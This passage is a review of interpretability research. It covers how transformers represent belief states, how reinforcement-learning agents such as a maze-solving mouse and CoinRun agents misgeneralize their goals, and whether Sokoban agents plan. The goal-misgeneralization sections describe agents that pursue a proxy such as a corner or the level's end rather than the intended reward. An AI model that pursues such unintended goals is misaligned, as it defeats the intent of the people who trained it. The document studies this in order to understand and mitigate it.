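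Computational mechanics, a theory of optimal prediction, generalizes this argument. To predict as well as possible, a system has to distinguish any two pasts that imply different futures. A recurrent network carries one internal state from symbol to symbol, so it must keep this information in that state. Shai and colleagues call the implication for transformers "much less obvious" and treat it as a hypothesis. A transformer can look back at all the earlier symbols, so it doesn't have to carry a summary of them. The theory also doesn't require a network to represent beliefs linearly. Rick Goldstein set a transformer's weights by hand so that it solved one of Shai and colleagues' tasks perfectly without a linear representation of the beliefs.

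### From three states to a fractal

The main test used a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states, each with its own symbol (A, B or C). At each step, the process stays in the same state with probability 0.9 or moves to one of the other two, with probability 0.05 each. It then outputs the new state's symbol with probability 0.85 or one of the other two symbols, with probability 0.075 each.

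An observer of Mess3 never becomes certain of the hidden state. If the observer starts with a probability of 1/3 for each state, seeing an A changes the belief to (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). Seeing a second A changes it to (0.975, 0.013, 0.013), while seeing a B instead would change it to (0.36, 0.59, 0.05).

Three probabilities that sum to 1 can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Seeing an A maps the set of possible beliefs to a smaller, distorted copy near one corner, and B and C do the same at the other two. The full set is therefore a fractal, made of three smaller copies of itself that each contain three even smaller copies.

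The original forum post about the experiment, from April 2024, calls the fractal an "a priori" prediction. The prediction and the result were published together, so no public record shows that the prediction came first. This matters less than usual because the fractal's shape follows from the probabilities of a process that Marzen and Crutchfield had already defined, so nobody could have adjusted the shape afterwards to match the network.

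### Finding the fractal

Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next symbol of Mess3 sequences. The model had one attention head per layer, a residual stream of 64 numbers and a context of ten symbols. It received no direct information about the hidden states.

They then ran the network on every possible input, recorded the final residual stream a, and calculated the correct belief b for each input. Using ordinary linear regression, they fitted a map

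b ≈ Wa + c

and plotted its output for every input. The result looked remarkably like the predicted fractal, though *Why would belief states have a fractal structure*, an explainer from the same month, calls it "very very noisy" and doubts that anyone would easily have spotted the repeating pattern without knowing to look for it.

With 64 numbers to combine, a linear map might be able to produce almost any shape. Shai and colleagues ran three controls for this:

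- They kept the fractal but assigned its points to the wrong inputs. The best linear map then sent every activation to the center of the triangle.
- They fitted the map on 20% of the data and tested it on the other 80%. The fractal was still there, with a similar error.
- They repeated the analysis at several points in training. The fractal emerged gradually, and the error of the fit fell along with the network's loss.

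These controls don't rule out that the network represents only the probabilities of the next symbol. In Mess3, the probability that the next symbol is A is 0.114 plus 0.659 times the belief in the first state, so anyone who knows the probabilities of all three symbols can work out the belief. A network that represented only those probabilities would produce the same fractal.

They therefore tested a second process, which outputs two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 possible beliefs, many of which give the same odds for the next bit. If the network represented only those odds, it would not need to distinguish such beliefs. But the distances between beliefs in the network's representation matched the distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched the distances between next-bit predictions (R² = 0.31).

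This result is somewhat weaker than the one for Mess3, because the whole geometry appeared only in the combined activations of all the layers, not in any single layer. The theory allows this, since the network can, before it produces its output, drop distinctions that don't affect the next bit. But combining layers also gives the linear map several times as many inputs, which makes a good fit easier to get, and the shuffling and held-out controls were for Mess3.

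The experiments confirmed an unusually specific prediction about what the network represents and the shape of that representation. The prediction followed from the training data and could easily have failed. It didn't cover how the network computes the belief, and Shai and colleagues note that they didn't test whether the network performs anything like a Bayesian update.

### How attention approximates the update

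Bayes' rule calculates each belief from the previous one, but attention processes all positions in parallel. The same problem arises in Othello, where the network has too few layers to replay the game move by move.

Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, studied one-layer transformers trained on different versions of Mess3. An attention head adds up contributions from earlier positions, and each contribution can depend only on the symbol at that position. They therefore replaced Bayes' rule with a sum of separate corrections:

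π + Σₙ [P(current state | symbol n steps ago) − π]

Here π is the belief before any symbols appear. In Mess3, each correction shrinks by a factor of 1 − 3x at each step, where x is the probability of moving to each of the other states.

The sum is only an approximation. With the original settings, x is 0.05 and the factor is 0.85. One A raises the probability of the first state from 0.33 to 0.85, a correction of 0.52. After two As, the sum is 0.33 + 0.52 + 0.85 × 0.52 = 1.29, but a probability can't exceed 1. The correct belief is 0.975, so a later part of the network has to move the result back into the triangle.

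As predicted, the trained networks' attention weights faded at about the rate the formula gives, and the vectors that attention added pointed towards the corners of a triangle. Right after attention, the activations formed a fractal that matched the formula but differed from the correct one. The next layer of neurons then warped it into the correct fractal, though Piotrowski and colleagues could not fully describe how.

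The formula was partly an explanation after the fact, since the intermediate fractal was unexpected and the researchers used the observed fading of attention to guess the mechanism. But they could test another of its consequences. When x is greater than 1/3, the factor 1 − 3x is negative, so a symbol's influence should switch between positive and negative with each step. Attention weights can't be negative, so this requires two heads, one to add and one to subtract. Networks with one head learned an incomplete geometry and made worse predictions, and adding a second head fixed this.

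The formula worked best when each state output its own symbol between 20 and 60% of the time, but in the original experiment the figure was 85%. The vectors for the first two positions pointed in the opposite direction from the one the formula implied, and Piotrowski and colleagues don't know why.

### Several processes at once

A complete belief quickly becomes too large to store. If five processes run side by side and each needs a two-dimensional belief, a joint belief about all of them takes 242 dimensions. If the processes are independent, five separate beliefs contain the same information in ten dimensions.

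In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on five such processes and encoded each combination of their outputs as one of 432 arbitrary symbols. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the activations, although the networks had room for many more. The beliefs about different processes lay in nearly perpendicular directions.

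The researchers then replaced some of the symbols with random ones. An observer can't tell which symbols are random, so the beliefs about the five processes become correlated, and storing them separately loses information. The networks still compressed their activations to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With a lot of noise, they later used more dimensions and recovered the lost accuracy. With 20% noise, they stayed close to storing the beliefs separately. The theory of optimal prediction doesn't imply this preference for separate storage, which seems to come from the architecture and training.

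Data can also come from several sources, and the belief must include which one is active. Simplex (2025), the research organization that Shai and Riechers founded, describes networks trained on sequences from 29 coins with different biases. On a fair coin, an ideal predictor at first gets worse, because a few early heads make a biased coin seem likely. The trained networks did the same. In a similar setting, Ray, Riechers and Shai used linear regression to recover a separate shape for each source, each growing or shrinking with the evidence for its source (*The geometry of nonergodic composition*).

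### Does the network use the belief?

All the linear fits are probes, so they can't show that the network uses the belief. Sometimes they don't even show that the network learned it. Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, trained small transformers on processes with four hidden states. A probe explained 78 to 93% of the variance in the correct beliefs, but it was about as accurate on an untrained transformer, and a probe given only the last four symbols did at least as well. The Mess3 result is better evidence of learning, because the detailed fractal was absent early in training.

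Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, tested the objection on Shai and colleagues' Mess3 network. They fitted a linear map by ordinary regression, as in the original experiment, and used it to edit the belief, but the network's predictions barely changed.

The reason lies in how regression sets its weights. Along each independent direction of variation in the activations, the weight is

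w = cov / (var + λ/n)

where cov is the covariance with the belief, var is the variance of the activations along that direction and n is the number of examples. Ordinary regression sets λ to zero. If the activations hardly vary along some direction, var is tiny, and even a trace of covariance produces an enormous weight. In the Mess3 network, one direction with almost no variance held over 90% of the map's squared weight.

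Setting λ above zero penalizes large weights. When λ was chosen by how well the edits worked, editing the belief changed the network's predictions mostly as Bayes' rule implies, and the error after editing fell from 0.21 to 0.002. But the map fitted with this penalty recovered the beliefs less accurately, and its fractal was visibly distorted. The network's output therefore depends on a rougher version of the fractal than the one in the original plot.

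The edit came just before the output, where the only remaining step turns activations into scores for the three symbols. Some distortion is expected there because these scores correspond to logarithms of probabilities. In Mess3, the odds for the next symbol also determine the belief, so the edit can't show whether the network uses the belief or just those odds. Repeating the edit in the middle layers of the network trained on random bits would be a better test.

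*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of a simpler method. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer on a process with three hidden states, and its output weights almost exactly matched those of the best linear predictor based on the last eight symbols. Such a predictor adds a separate contribution for each of those symbols, much like the sum Piotrowski and colleagues derived, but doesn't perform the full update.

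Dai and colleagues also gave sequences from hidden Markov models to Qwen3-1.7B, a language model pretrained on ordinary data. A linear map recovered a noisy version of the belief fractal from its activations. Replacing the relevant part of the activations with values from another sequence shifted the model's predictions towards those for that sequence. In the first few layers, though, the belief was sometimes readable even where replacing the whole residual stream vector at that position did not shift the predictions in this way. In another model, OLMo-2-1B, the belief was readable but none of the replacements worked. They conclude that language models approximate the belief from a limited window of recent symbols, even when a longer memory would give better predictions.

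The theory is much harder to test on ordinary text, because nobody can calculate the correct beliefs. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports 13 groups of features in Gemma-2-9B that might form triangles or their higher-dimensional equivalents. It calls this evidence preliminary, because features can fill a triangular region even when the position inside it doesn't help predict anything.

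## Maze solving: whether the agent learned one goal or several

The networks in the Othello and hidden-state experiments only predict symbols, but an agent trained by reinforcement learning chooses actions, so we can ask what goal it has learned. Hubinger and colleagues imagined an agent that finds only red doors in training and later must choose between doors and red things. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained real agents in similar situations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Other researchers then looked inside one of these agents, a simulated mouse that searches mazes for cheese.

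### Agents that learned the wrong goal

Langosco and colleagues used simple video games whose layout changes every time. In CoinRun, the agent runs past enemies and obstacles and earns its only reward by touching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end, a clear case of goal misgeneralization.

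Their formal definition compares two explanations of an agent's path through new levels. Either the agent is pursuing some goal, or it is a device following an arbitrary rule. An agent misgeneralizes if it earns little reward but its path is more probable under the first explanation. This definition refers only to behavior, so it leaves open what the goal is like inside the network and whether there is only one. In CoinRun, the part of the network that chooses actions seemed to have learned "move right", while the part that estimates future reward had learned to value a particular location.

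Varying the coin's position during training, even by placing it randomly in only 2% of levels, made the agent much more likely to go for it. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) spread the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level, and the trained agent then collected coins anywhere in the level.

The bad habit was harder to remove in mazes. The agent, a mouse, starts at the bottom left and earns a reward for reaching the cheese. When the cheese was always in the top-right corner during training, the mouse learned to go to that corner and ignored cheese elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues then placed the cheese at random within a square region at the top right, using a larger region for each new agent. Going to the corner no longer guaranteed a reward, but the agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large, which the researchers found somewhat surprising.

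Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, worked out when training can produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal. If the total reward in a level is between 0 and 1, and pursuing the wrong goal is a mistake in a fraction α of the training levels, an agent that always pursues the wrong goal loses at most α on average. Training that only gets within ε of the best possible average may therefore produce such an agent if α is no larger than ε. The researchers suggest training on levels chosen by an adversary to maximize the agent's shortfall from the best possible reward. In their experiments, this made misgeneralization less common but didn't always prevent it.

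Their theorem describes what training allows but doesn't predict what it will produce. It also doesn't explain the mouse trained with cheese in a larger region. An agent that went to the corner square and stopped would usually miss the cheese, so it would lose far more than a small ε. The mouse must have learned something about cheese as well.

### Three theories and a questionnaire

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied the mouse that Langosco and colleagues had trained with cheese in the top-right 5 × 5 squares. Alex Turner, one of the main proponents of shard theory, supervised the project. The network controlling the mouse has 3.5 million weights and 15 convolutional layers, which process an image by sliding small filters across it. It receives a picture of the whole maze, has no memory, and outputs probabilities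 for moving in each of the four directions or staying put. It learned to reach the cheese in nearly every training maze. The team then tested it with cheese placed anywhere in the maze.

The interesting mazes are those in which the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner split. Mini and colleagues call the square where this happens the decision square. The theories of learned goals make different predictions about it:

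- If the mouse has a single internal objective, such as reaching the cheese or reaching the corner, it should choose the same one every time. A more flexible version allows for discounting, which makes a reward d steps away worth γᵈ times its full value, with γ slightly below 1. The mouse might then skip distant cheese, but only the number of steps should matter.
- If it has contextual goals, cheese and corner should both attract it, each more strongly in situations like those in which it earned rewards during training. Cheese should attract it more when it is nearby and when it is close to the top right. How close the cheese looks could matter as well as how many steps away it is.
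- If it seeks reward, it should go to the cheese, since it has no other way to earn any. An agent that simply wanted cheese would do the same, so this maze can't distinguish the two.

Less than two weeks before the team published its results, it invited the public to predict them. Turner's *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* asked people to divide their confidence between a single objective that the network plans over, several contextual goals, and "something else weirder". Four people gave numbers:

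| Single objective | Several contextual goals | Something weirder |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | "depends on your definition" | 99% |
| 10% | 60% | 30% |
| 10% | 20% | 70% |
| 80% | 15% | 5% |

Everyone had the same description of the training, so that description didn't settle the question. They agreed more on whether the team would conclude that the network combined one part that roughly pursued cheese with another that pursued the corner. Those who gave a number put the probability of that conclusion between 60 and 85%.

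The questionnaire is a better record of predictions than most cases in this field have, but it isn't perfect. One respondent had already heard a little about the results. The thread also stayed open, so the questionnaire's date doesn't prove that every answer came before the results. The team had already finished its first experiments when it wrote the questions, and it kept its own predictions private.

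### What decides the route

Mini and colleagues ran the mouse in 10,000 random mazes and kept the 5,239 that had a decision square and had cheese outside the training region. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so someone who always guessed "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of measurements into a probability. Using three distances, it predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4% of mazes that they had held back for testing. The mouse was less likely to reach the cheese when any of these distances was larger:

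| Distance | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|
| Straight line from the cheese to the top-right square | 75.9% |
| Steps from the decision square to the cheese | 81.9% |
| Straight line from the decision square to the cheese | 81.7% |

So the choice isn't random, and the mouse doesn't pursue the same target in every maze. This rules out the simplest single-goal explanation.

The effect of straight-line distance from the decision square matters most for the discounting version. Suppose the cheese in one maze is two squares away in a straight line but behind a wall, so the open route takes ten steps. In another maze, the cheese is ten steps away down a straight corridor. A discounting agent values the cheese at γ¹⁰ of the full amount in both mazes, so it should treat them alike. The regression suggests the mouse is more likely to go for the cheese behind the wall.

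The team first reported this in March 2023 in a forum post with the same title as the paper, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*. They wrote that shard reasoning had predicted the effect, and that testing for it was the one behavioral experiment Turner proposed before the project. This is the most useful kind of prediction because it contradicts a rival theory. Only the team's own statement supports the claim that they predicted it, though, because they left the review of their recorded predictions for later.

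The straight-line distance also has the weakest effect of the three. In these mazes, the two distances from the decision square to the cheese are strongly correlated (0.89), which makes their effects hard to separate, and dropping the straight-line distance lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points. In a second batch of mazes, including it sometimes didn't improve accuracy at all. Mini and colleagues also ran the regression on 13 of the agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained with different cheese regions, including this one. The straight-line effect was zero or the opposite of what was expected in four of them, while the other two distances had the expected effect in all 13.

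The distance from the cheese to the corner is the best predictor, and it fits contextual goals well, since all the cheese in training was near the corner. But a single objective could also produce this pattern. Suppose the mouse gains a little value on every turn it spends near the corner and some more for touching cheese. It would prefer cheese near the corner, because fetching it doesn't require a long trip away. A flexible enough objective can fit almost any behavior, so the two descriptions should be judged by which predicts better with fewer adjustments.

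A fourth distance, the straight line from the decision square to the corner, shows how easy it is to explain a result that isn't real. The team included it in the first analysis, expecting that a mouse farther from the corner would be less likely to choose the cheese because its situation would be less like training. The coefficient had the opposite sign, and the team said it was confused. One reader replied that the sign made sense because a more distant corner is less worth walking to. Another gave the better answer, that correlated measurements can make even the sign of a coefficient misleading. On its own, the fourth distance predicted the outcome no better than always guessing "cheese", and the team later dropped it as a statistical artifact.

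The team also had to correct its description of the mouse's goals. It had expected a cheese goal and a corner goal, so it treated mazes where the mouse went to neither as exceptions. But in some mazes, the mouse reliably ends up in a dead end short of the corner. The team concluded in its forum post that "cheese plus corner" is too simple, although the mouse probably does have some kind of corner goal.

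### Tracking the cheese inside the network

Each filter in a convolutional layer produces a grid of activations, called a channel, that roughly lines up with the image. About halfway through, the mouse's network has 128 channels of 16 × 16 activations. Mini and colleagues moved the cheese around a maze and found 11 of these channels in which high activations followed it. In one of these, channel 55, activations were positive where the cheese was and negative elsewhere. Setting this channel to zero made the mouse slightly less likely to seek cheese and had no other obvious effect.

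They then used activation patching to test whether these channels matter because they track the cheese. They ran the network on a second maze and copied the activations of the 11 channels into a run on the first. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, the patch should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes, however different the walls are. When the cheese is somewhere else in the second maze, the mouse should act as if the cheese had moved there.

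At the decision squares of 200 mazes, the mouse's most likely move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place and in 11% when it was in the same place. This is much better evidence of the channels' role than removing them would be, although the 11% shows that they also carry some other information.

A broader measure gave weaker results. The team averaged the change in the mouse's action probabilities over every free square in 30 mazes, and repeated this with 11 other channels chosen at random:

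| Replaced channels | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

By this measure, about 70% of the effect of replacing the cheese channels remained even when the cheese was in the same place. Turner found that the cheese's position mattered less than the hypothesis implied. One likely reason is that the average gives little weight to decision squares, where the position matters most. The team also suspected that it had picked channels with unusually large effects of every kind. When the mouse has to choose, these channels seem to contribute mainly the position of the cheese, but the hypothesis that they carry nothing else is false.

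The most striking experiment changed just one of the 32,768 activations. When Mini and colleagues set an activation in channel 55 to 5.5, the mouse often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked best for places near its usual route to the top right and often failed elsewhere. To measure success, they took the probability of each correct move on the direct path to a square and calculated the geometric mean:

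P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t)

In 13 × 13 mazes without cheese, the mouse's probability of taking each step towards a target square, averaged over all squares, was 0.647 with channel 55 edited and 0.695 with all 11 channels edited. At 0.647 per step, it has only about a 1% chance of walking straight to a square ten steps away. Placing real cheese on a square attracted the mouse more strongly than either edit, so other parts of the network must also help it find cheese.

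The team could also make the mouse mostly ignore cheese. For each maze, they recorded the network's activations with the mouse at the starting square, both with and without cheese in the maze. They then subtracted the difference, which they called the cheese vector, from the activations at every step. Across 100 mazes, this greatly reduced the probability of moving towards the cheese at the decision square. When they instead added random numbers of similar size, the mouse behaved incoherently.

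At the starting square, subtracting the vector has to give the same result as removing the cheese, by arithmetic. The match isn't guaranteed at other squares, because the activations change as the mouse moves. The vector even worked in other mazes if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position.

Turner later found a similar vector for the corner by comparing a maze with a copy in which an open path led further into the top right. Adding this vector made the mouse more likely to go all the way to the corner. Adding it while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects. Oddly, neither subtracting the corner vector nor adding the cheese vector did anything.

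### Is it a goal or a belief?

One reader of the forum post asked why channel 55 should count as part of a motivation to seek cheese, since it might only hold the network's belief about where the cheese is. If you convince a hungry person that a restaurant has moved to another street, they will walk there, but you haven't changed what they want.

Turner replied that "cheese-seeking motivation" is shorthand for the part of the computation that draws the mouse to a place, which is normally where the cheese is. By this definition, changing where the network locates the cheese is one way to change the motivation. Turner added that any motivation must ultimately consist of simple operations that don't look like motivations, so people will often be tempted to look at one of them and ask where the real motivation is. According to another reply, different cheese channels seem to encourage cheese-seeking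 under slightly different conditions, which we wouldn't expect if they were just copies of the same map.

Turner is right that a goal must consist of something in the network. But this definition makes goals too easy to find, because it seems to include everything that helps the network locate the cheese, even a filter that detects yellow pixels. To identify the mouse's goals, we need to distinguish which parts of the network detect the cheese from how strongly they affect the mouse's choice of move.

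The experiments mostly fit the belief interpretation. The mouse sometimes ignores an edited location, just as it sometimes ignores real cheese, so the edit seems to change the cheese's apparent location without making the cheese more important. In many mazes, subtracting the cheese vector has the same effect on behavior as removing the cheese from the maze, although in a few it doesn't. This interpretation also explains why adding the vector has no effect, since the network already detects the cheese.

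It might also explain the corner vector. Turner obtained that vector by comparing a maze with an open path to the far corner to one without. Adding the vector could therefore make the network act as if that path existed. If the maze has no such path, subtracting the vector would have nothing to remove.

To find a goal rather than a belief, researchers would need an edit that changes how far the mouse will go for the cheese but not where the cheese seems to be. For example, the edit might make the mouse fetch cheese that it normally ignores because the cheese is far from the corner. None of these edits clearly does this. They show that the network represents the position of the cheese and uses it to choose moves. Most of the evidence for several goals still comes from behavior.

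The distinction matters for controlling more capable agents. The reader who raised the objection argued that if an agent makes complicated plans, changing its beliefs won't reliably produce the behavior we want. Turner agreed and said the project's main purpose was to understand how learned motivations are structured.

### How the predictions did

Some of the predictions had clearer outcomes than others:

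| Prediction | Confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The network plans over a single objective | 0.5 to 80% (public) | No evidence for it, and the simplest versions fail |
| It has several contextual goals | 15 to 60% (public) | Fits the behavior, but nobody isolated the goals inside |
| It combines a cheese part and a corner part | 60 to 85% (public) | Roughly right, but too simple |
| Straight-line distance to the cheese matters | Not published (Turner's team) | Probably, but the effect is small and some similar agents lack it |
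| The cheese vector works in at least 7 of 14 related agents | 80% (Turner) | Yes, in at least 12 |
| Small edits won't send the mouse to the top left or bottom right of very large mazes a third of the time | 75% (public) | Probably half right |

The outcome in the last row depends on Turner's rough estimate that edits succeed about 50% of the time for the top left and 14% for the bottom right. The prediction in that row is a good one because it included a threshold. "Something weirder" is almost impossible to score, because someone who gave it 99% could cite the dead ends as confirmation, and so could someone who expected a completely different kind of weirdness.

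The contextual-goals prediction did better than the single-objective one, but the choice of network favored it. Hubinger and colleagues expected heuristics rather than search in networks that take little compute to run compared with their training. This network has to choose each move in a single pass through 15 layers, with no memory of earlier moves. It would be hard to fit much search into that pass, so their argument gives little reason to expect this network to plan toward an objective. The result does count against the view that every trained agent plans this way.

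Turner also used the mouse to criticize the idea that training first selects for whatever gets the most reward and then lets the network's natural tendencies break ties. With cheese spread over a 5 × 5 region, going to the corner often earns no reward. If training selected for reward first, Turner argued, it should have produced an agent that always goes to the cheese. A reader doubted that anyone held this view, because it would predict that networks memorize their training levels.

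I don't think the mouse refutes the idea in any case:

A policy of "go to the top right, then fetch the cheese when it is close" earns full reward in training and can still ignore cheese elsewhere. The mouse shows that a policy can earn full reward in training without having one simple goal that explains all of its behavior.

### One set of channels for several targets

The mouse looks for only one kind of object. In the game Heist, an agent has to collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open the locks between it and a gem. Researchers who looked inside a small network trained on Heist expected it might have separate channels for each target, like the mouse's cheese channels. They found that the same channels responded to all the keys and the gem, but at different levels.

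The agent collected the keys in a habitual order. In a maze with no locks, where it could have gone straight to the gem, it still collected the blue key first about 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one of the later layers made it go for the green key first 94% of the time, and subtracting 5.8 made it go for the red key first in 52% of trials.

Negative activations seem to mark the parts of the maze where the agent still has something to collect. When it picks up an item, the activations around that place rise to near zero. Adding a constant to the whole layer therefore makes the game look further along, as if the agent already had the blue key. This doesn't explain why subtracting one leads the agent to the red key. But a more precise test supports the basic idea. When the researchers set the activations for some parts of the maze to zero, the agent avoided those parts and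 went to a target elsewhere.

This complicates the idea that goals are separate circuits competing for control, since a network can switch between targets by changing the level of a shared signal. Heist may encourage this because its targets come in a fixed order and only one matters at a time, whereas the cheese and the corner can attract the mouse at the same time. Most of the results also come from a single stage of training in one small network.

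Langosco and colleagues saw similar behavior in a game they adapted from Heist. Their agent earned rewards only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was valuable. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, though the extra keys were useless.

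### Predicting preferences from training history

Langosco and colleagues could say that agents tend to learn goals easier than the intended one, but they could not say which goals. In another of their mazes, they trained an agent to find a yellow line and then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, a preference for color over shape that their account does not imply.

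Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to make such predictions quantitative. They trained 298 agents to find objects, such as a red cross or a blue ring, in small mazes. Some agents trained on one target, and others trained on one target and then another. Some mazes also contained a distractor, an object that earned no reward. The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. They tested all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including colors and shapes that had never been targets.

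The agents were never trained to choose between two unfamiliar objects, but their choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that the probability of choosing A over B depended only on the difference between their scores. Scores based on three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's favorite in 90% of the remaining pairs, excluding near ties.

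Shape usually mattered more than color, the opposite of what happened with the yellow gem. But this depended on the shape. An agent trained on a red cross mainly went for crosses, while one trained on a red diamond mainly went for red things. Networks may have no general preference between shape and color.

To predict these preferences, Brown and Young represent an agent by a list w of just ten numbers, one for each color and shape. If φ is a list that marks an object's features, the object's value to the agent is

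v = φ · Sw

and the predicted probability that the agent reaches it, when there is nothing else in the maze, is eᵛ/(1 + eᵛ). The matrix S describes how quickly the agent learns each feature and how much it confuses one feature with another. Brown and Young call the method latent policy gradients, because it simulates reinforcement learning on these ten numbers instead of the millions of weights in the real network. In mazes without distractors, training on an object raises its value towards a fixed target, 1/τ. If training continues long enough, the numbers become

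w + [(1/τ − φ · Sw) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ

A simplified example shows what this implies. Suppose that the agent learns all features equally fast and never confuses them, that every number starts at zero, and that the target value is 2. The agent trains first on a red cross and then on a red plus:

| | Red | Cross | Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the red cross | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After the red plus | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

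In the second stage, the agent already values red at 1, so it needs only 1 more to reach the target value. Training splits this between red and plus, so the agent values plus at less than the 1 it would have learned from training only on the red plus. The agent would now choose a blue cross over a blue plus, although it trained on pluses more recently. Brown and Young found both patterns in their real agents. Features of an early target kept their value through later training, and when two targets shared a feature, the agents learned to value the second target's new feature less.

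They had already seen these patterns when they presented the method, so explaining them isn't a strong test. A better test is whether the method can predict agents that it wasn't fitted to. It uses 57 adjustable numbers for all 298 agents. When Brown and Young set these using only agents with one stage of training, the average error for agents with two stages was 0.185, compared with 0.378 for guessing that every outcome was equally likely. (The error is a measure of the mismatch between predicted and observed probabilities, where zero is perfect.)

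When fitted to all the agents, the method had an error of 0.151, compared with 0.368 for guessing. No method that adds up separate values for color and shape could get below 0.125, so this one achieved nearly 90% of the possible improvement over guessing. It correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often in 87.7% of cases, or 79.0% when Brown and Young left out the episodes in which the agent reached neither. A version that used only the last stage of training had a clearly higher error, 0.204. A version that used both stages but not their order did almost as well as the full method, at 0.153. An agent's preferences therefore depend heavily on its earlier training, but on average much less on the order of the stages.

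These preferences don't establish that the agents have a single, consistent objective, because the experiment wasn't designed to detect contextual goals. Each preference is an average over 100 random mazes, which hides any effect of distance or position, and those effects were the main evidence that the mouse's goals depend on context. Brown and Young also trained each agent only once and used a single architecture. They studied only behavior, so we don't yet know whether the networks contain anything like the ten numbers.

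## Sokoban and chess: planning in networks trained without a planner

Sokoban and chess are more promising places to look for planning than the maze-solving mouse, because in both games a tempting move can ruin the position many moves later. In Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level impossible to solve.

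Traditionally, researchers who wanted an agent to plan gave it a model of its environment and a search procedure for trying out moves in that model. Model-free reinforcement learning, which adjusts behavior directly from rewards, provides neither, so one would naturally expect it to produce a reactive agent that has good habits but doesn't consider later moves. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) acknowledge in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* that many definitions of planning require an explicit model.

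They nevertheless proposed that a general-purpose network could learn to plan from model-free training alone. Such a network can in principle represent a planning algorithm, and there are far too many possible levels for it to memorize. Hubinger and colleagues argued that varied tasks favor internal search, which also supports this proposal because the Sokoban agents trained on up to 900,000 different levels.

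### What would count as planning?

Guez and colleagues defined planning by behavior. A planning agent should cope with new situations, learn from relatively little data and do better when it has extra time. The trouble is that a well-tuned bundle of heuristics might do all of this too. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) give a definition that researchers can test inside the network. A plan is a sequence of possible future actions, and an agent plans if it:

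1. forms plans,
2. evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and
3. chooses its actions under their influence.

Researchers can test the first condition by using a probe to predict the agent's future actions from its activations. For the second, they need signs that the agent drops or repairs bad plans. For the third, they can edit the plan and check whether the agent's behavior changes to match.

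Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, distinguish planning from search. They define search as generating several plans, which may be incomplete, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the plan with the highest value. An agent that plans a single route and keeps repairing it could meet all three of Bush and colleagues' conditions without searching. The distinction matters because the learned-optimization argument is about search.

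It also helps to break "the agent plans" into smaller claims that can fail separately. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) does this for Sokoban. Its list includes whether the agent refines plans over time, revises routes that don't work, builds plans from both the boxes and the targets, and builds several at once.

### An agent that plays better after waiting

Guez and colleagues called their architecture a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. The best-studied version has three layers and runs through them three times before each move, which makes nine layers of computation in sequence. Each run is called a tick. The network also has a memory that lasts from one move to the next. In each layer, this memory consists of 32 channels, each a grid with one number per square of the board.

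After a billion steps of training, the DRC solved 99% of new levels. For comparison, Guez and colleagues trained three architectures with built-in planning structure, which solved between 56 and 84%. But an ordinary deep image network with no memory solved 96%, so solving most levels is not, on its own, good evidence of planning.

Guez and colleagues added up to ten steps at the start of each level during which the agent's actions had no effect. With these "thinking steps", the DRC solved about 5% more levels of medium difficulty. A similar network whose memory wasn't shaped like the board didn't improve.

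Taufeeque and colleagues found that the agent also sometimes gives itself extra time by walking in a circle without touching a box, although it loses 0.1 points for every step. Most of these circles start within the first five steps of a level, and giving the agent six thinking steps at the start eliminated about 75% of the early ones. When the researchers replaced a circle with waiting, the agent usually then followed the same path as before. They also trained agents that lost fewer points for standing still than for walking, and these agents stood still more often.

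This counts against the view that the agent only reacts to the board, because the board is the same at the end of a circle as at the beginning. Something in the agent's memory must have changed in a useful way, but behavior alone doesn't show that what changed was a plan.

### Reading and editing the plan

Bush and colleagues guessed that the agent would represent its plan square by square, since each move in Sokoban affects only neighboring squares and the DRC's memory is laid out like the board. They trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The probes could also predict "never" for either one.

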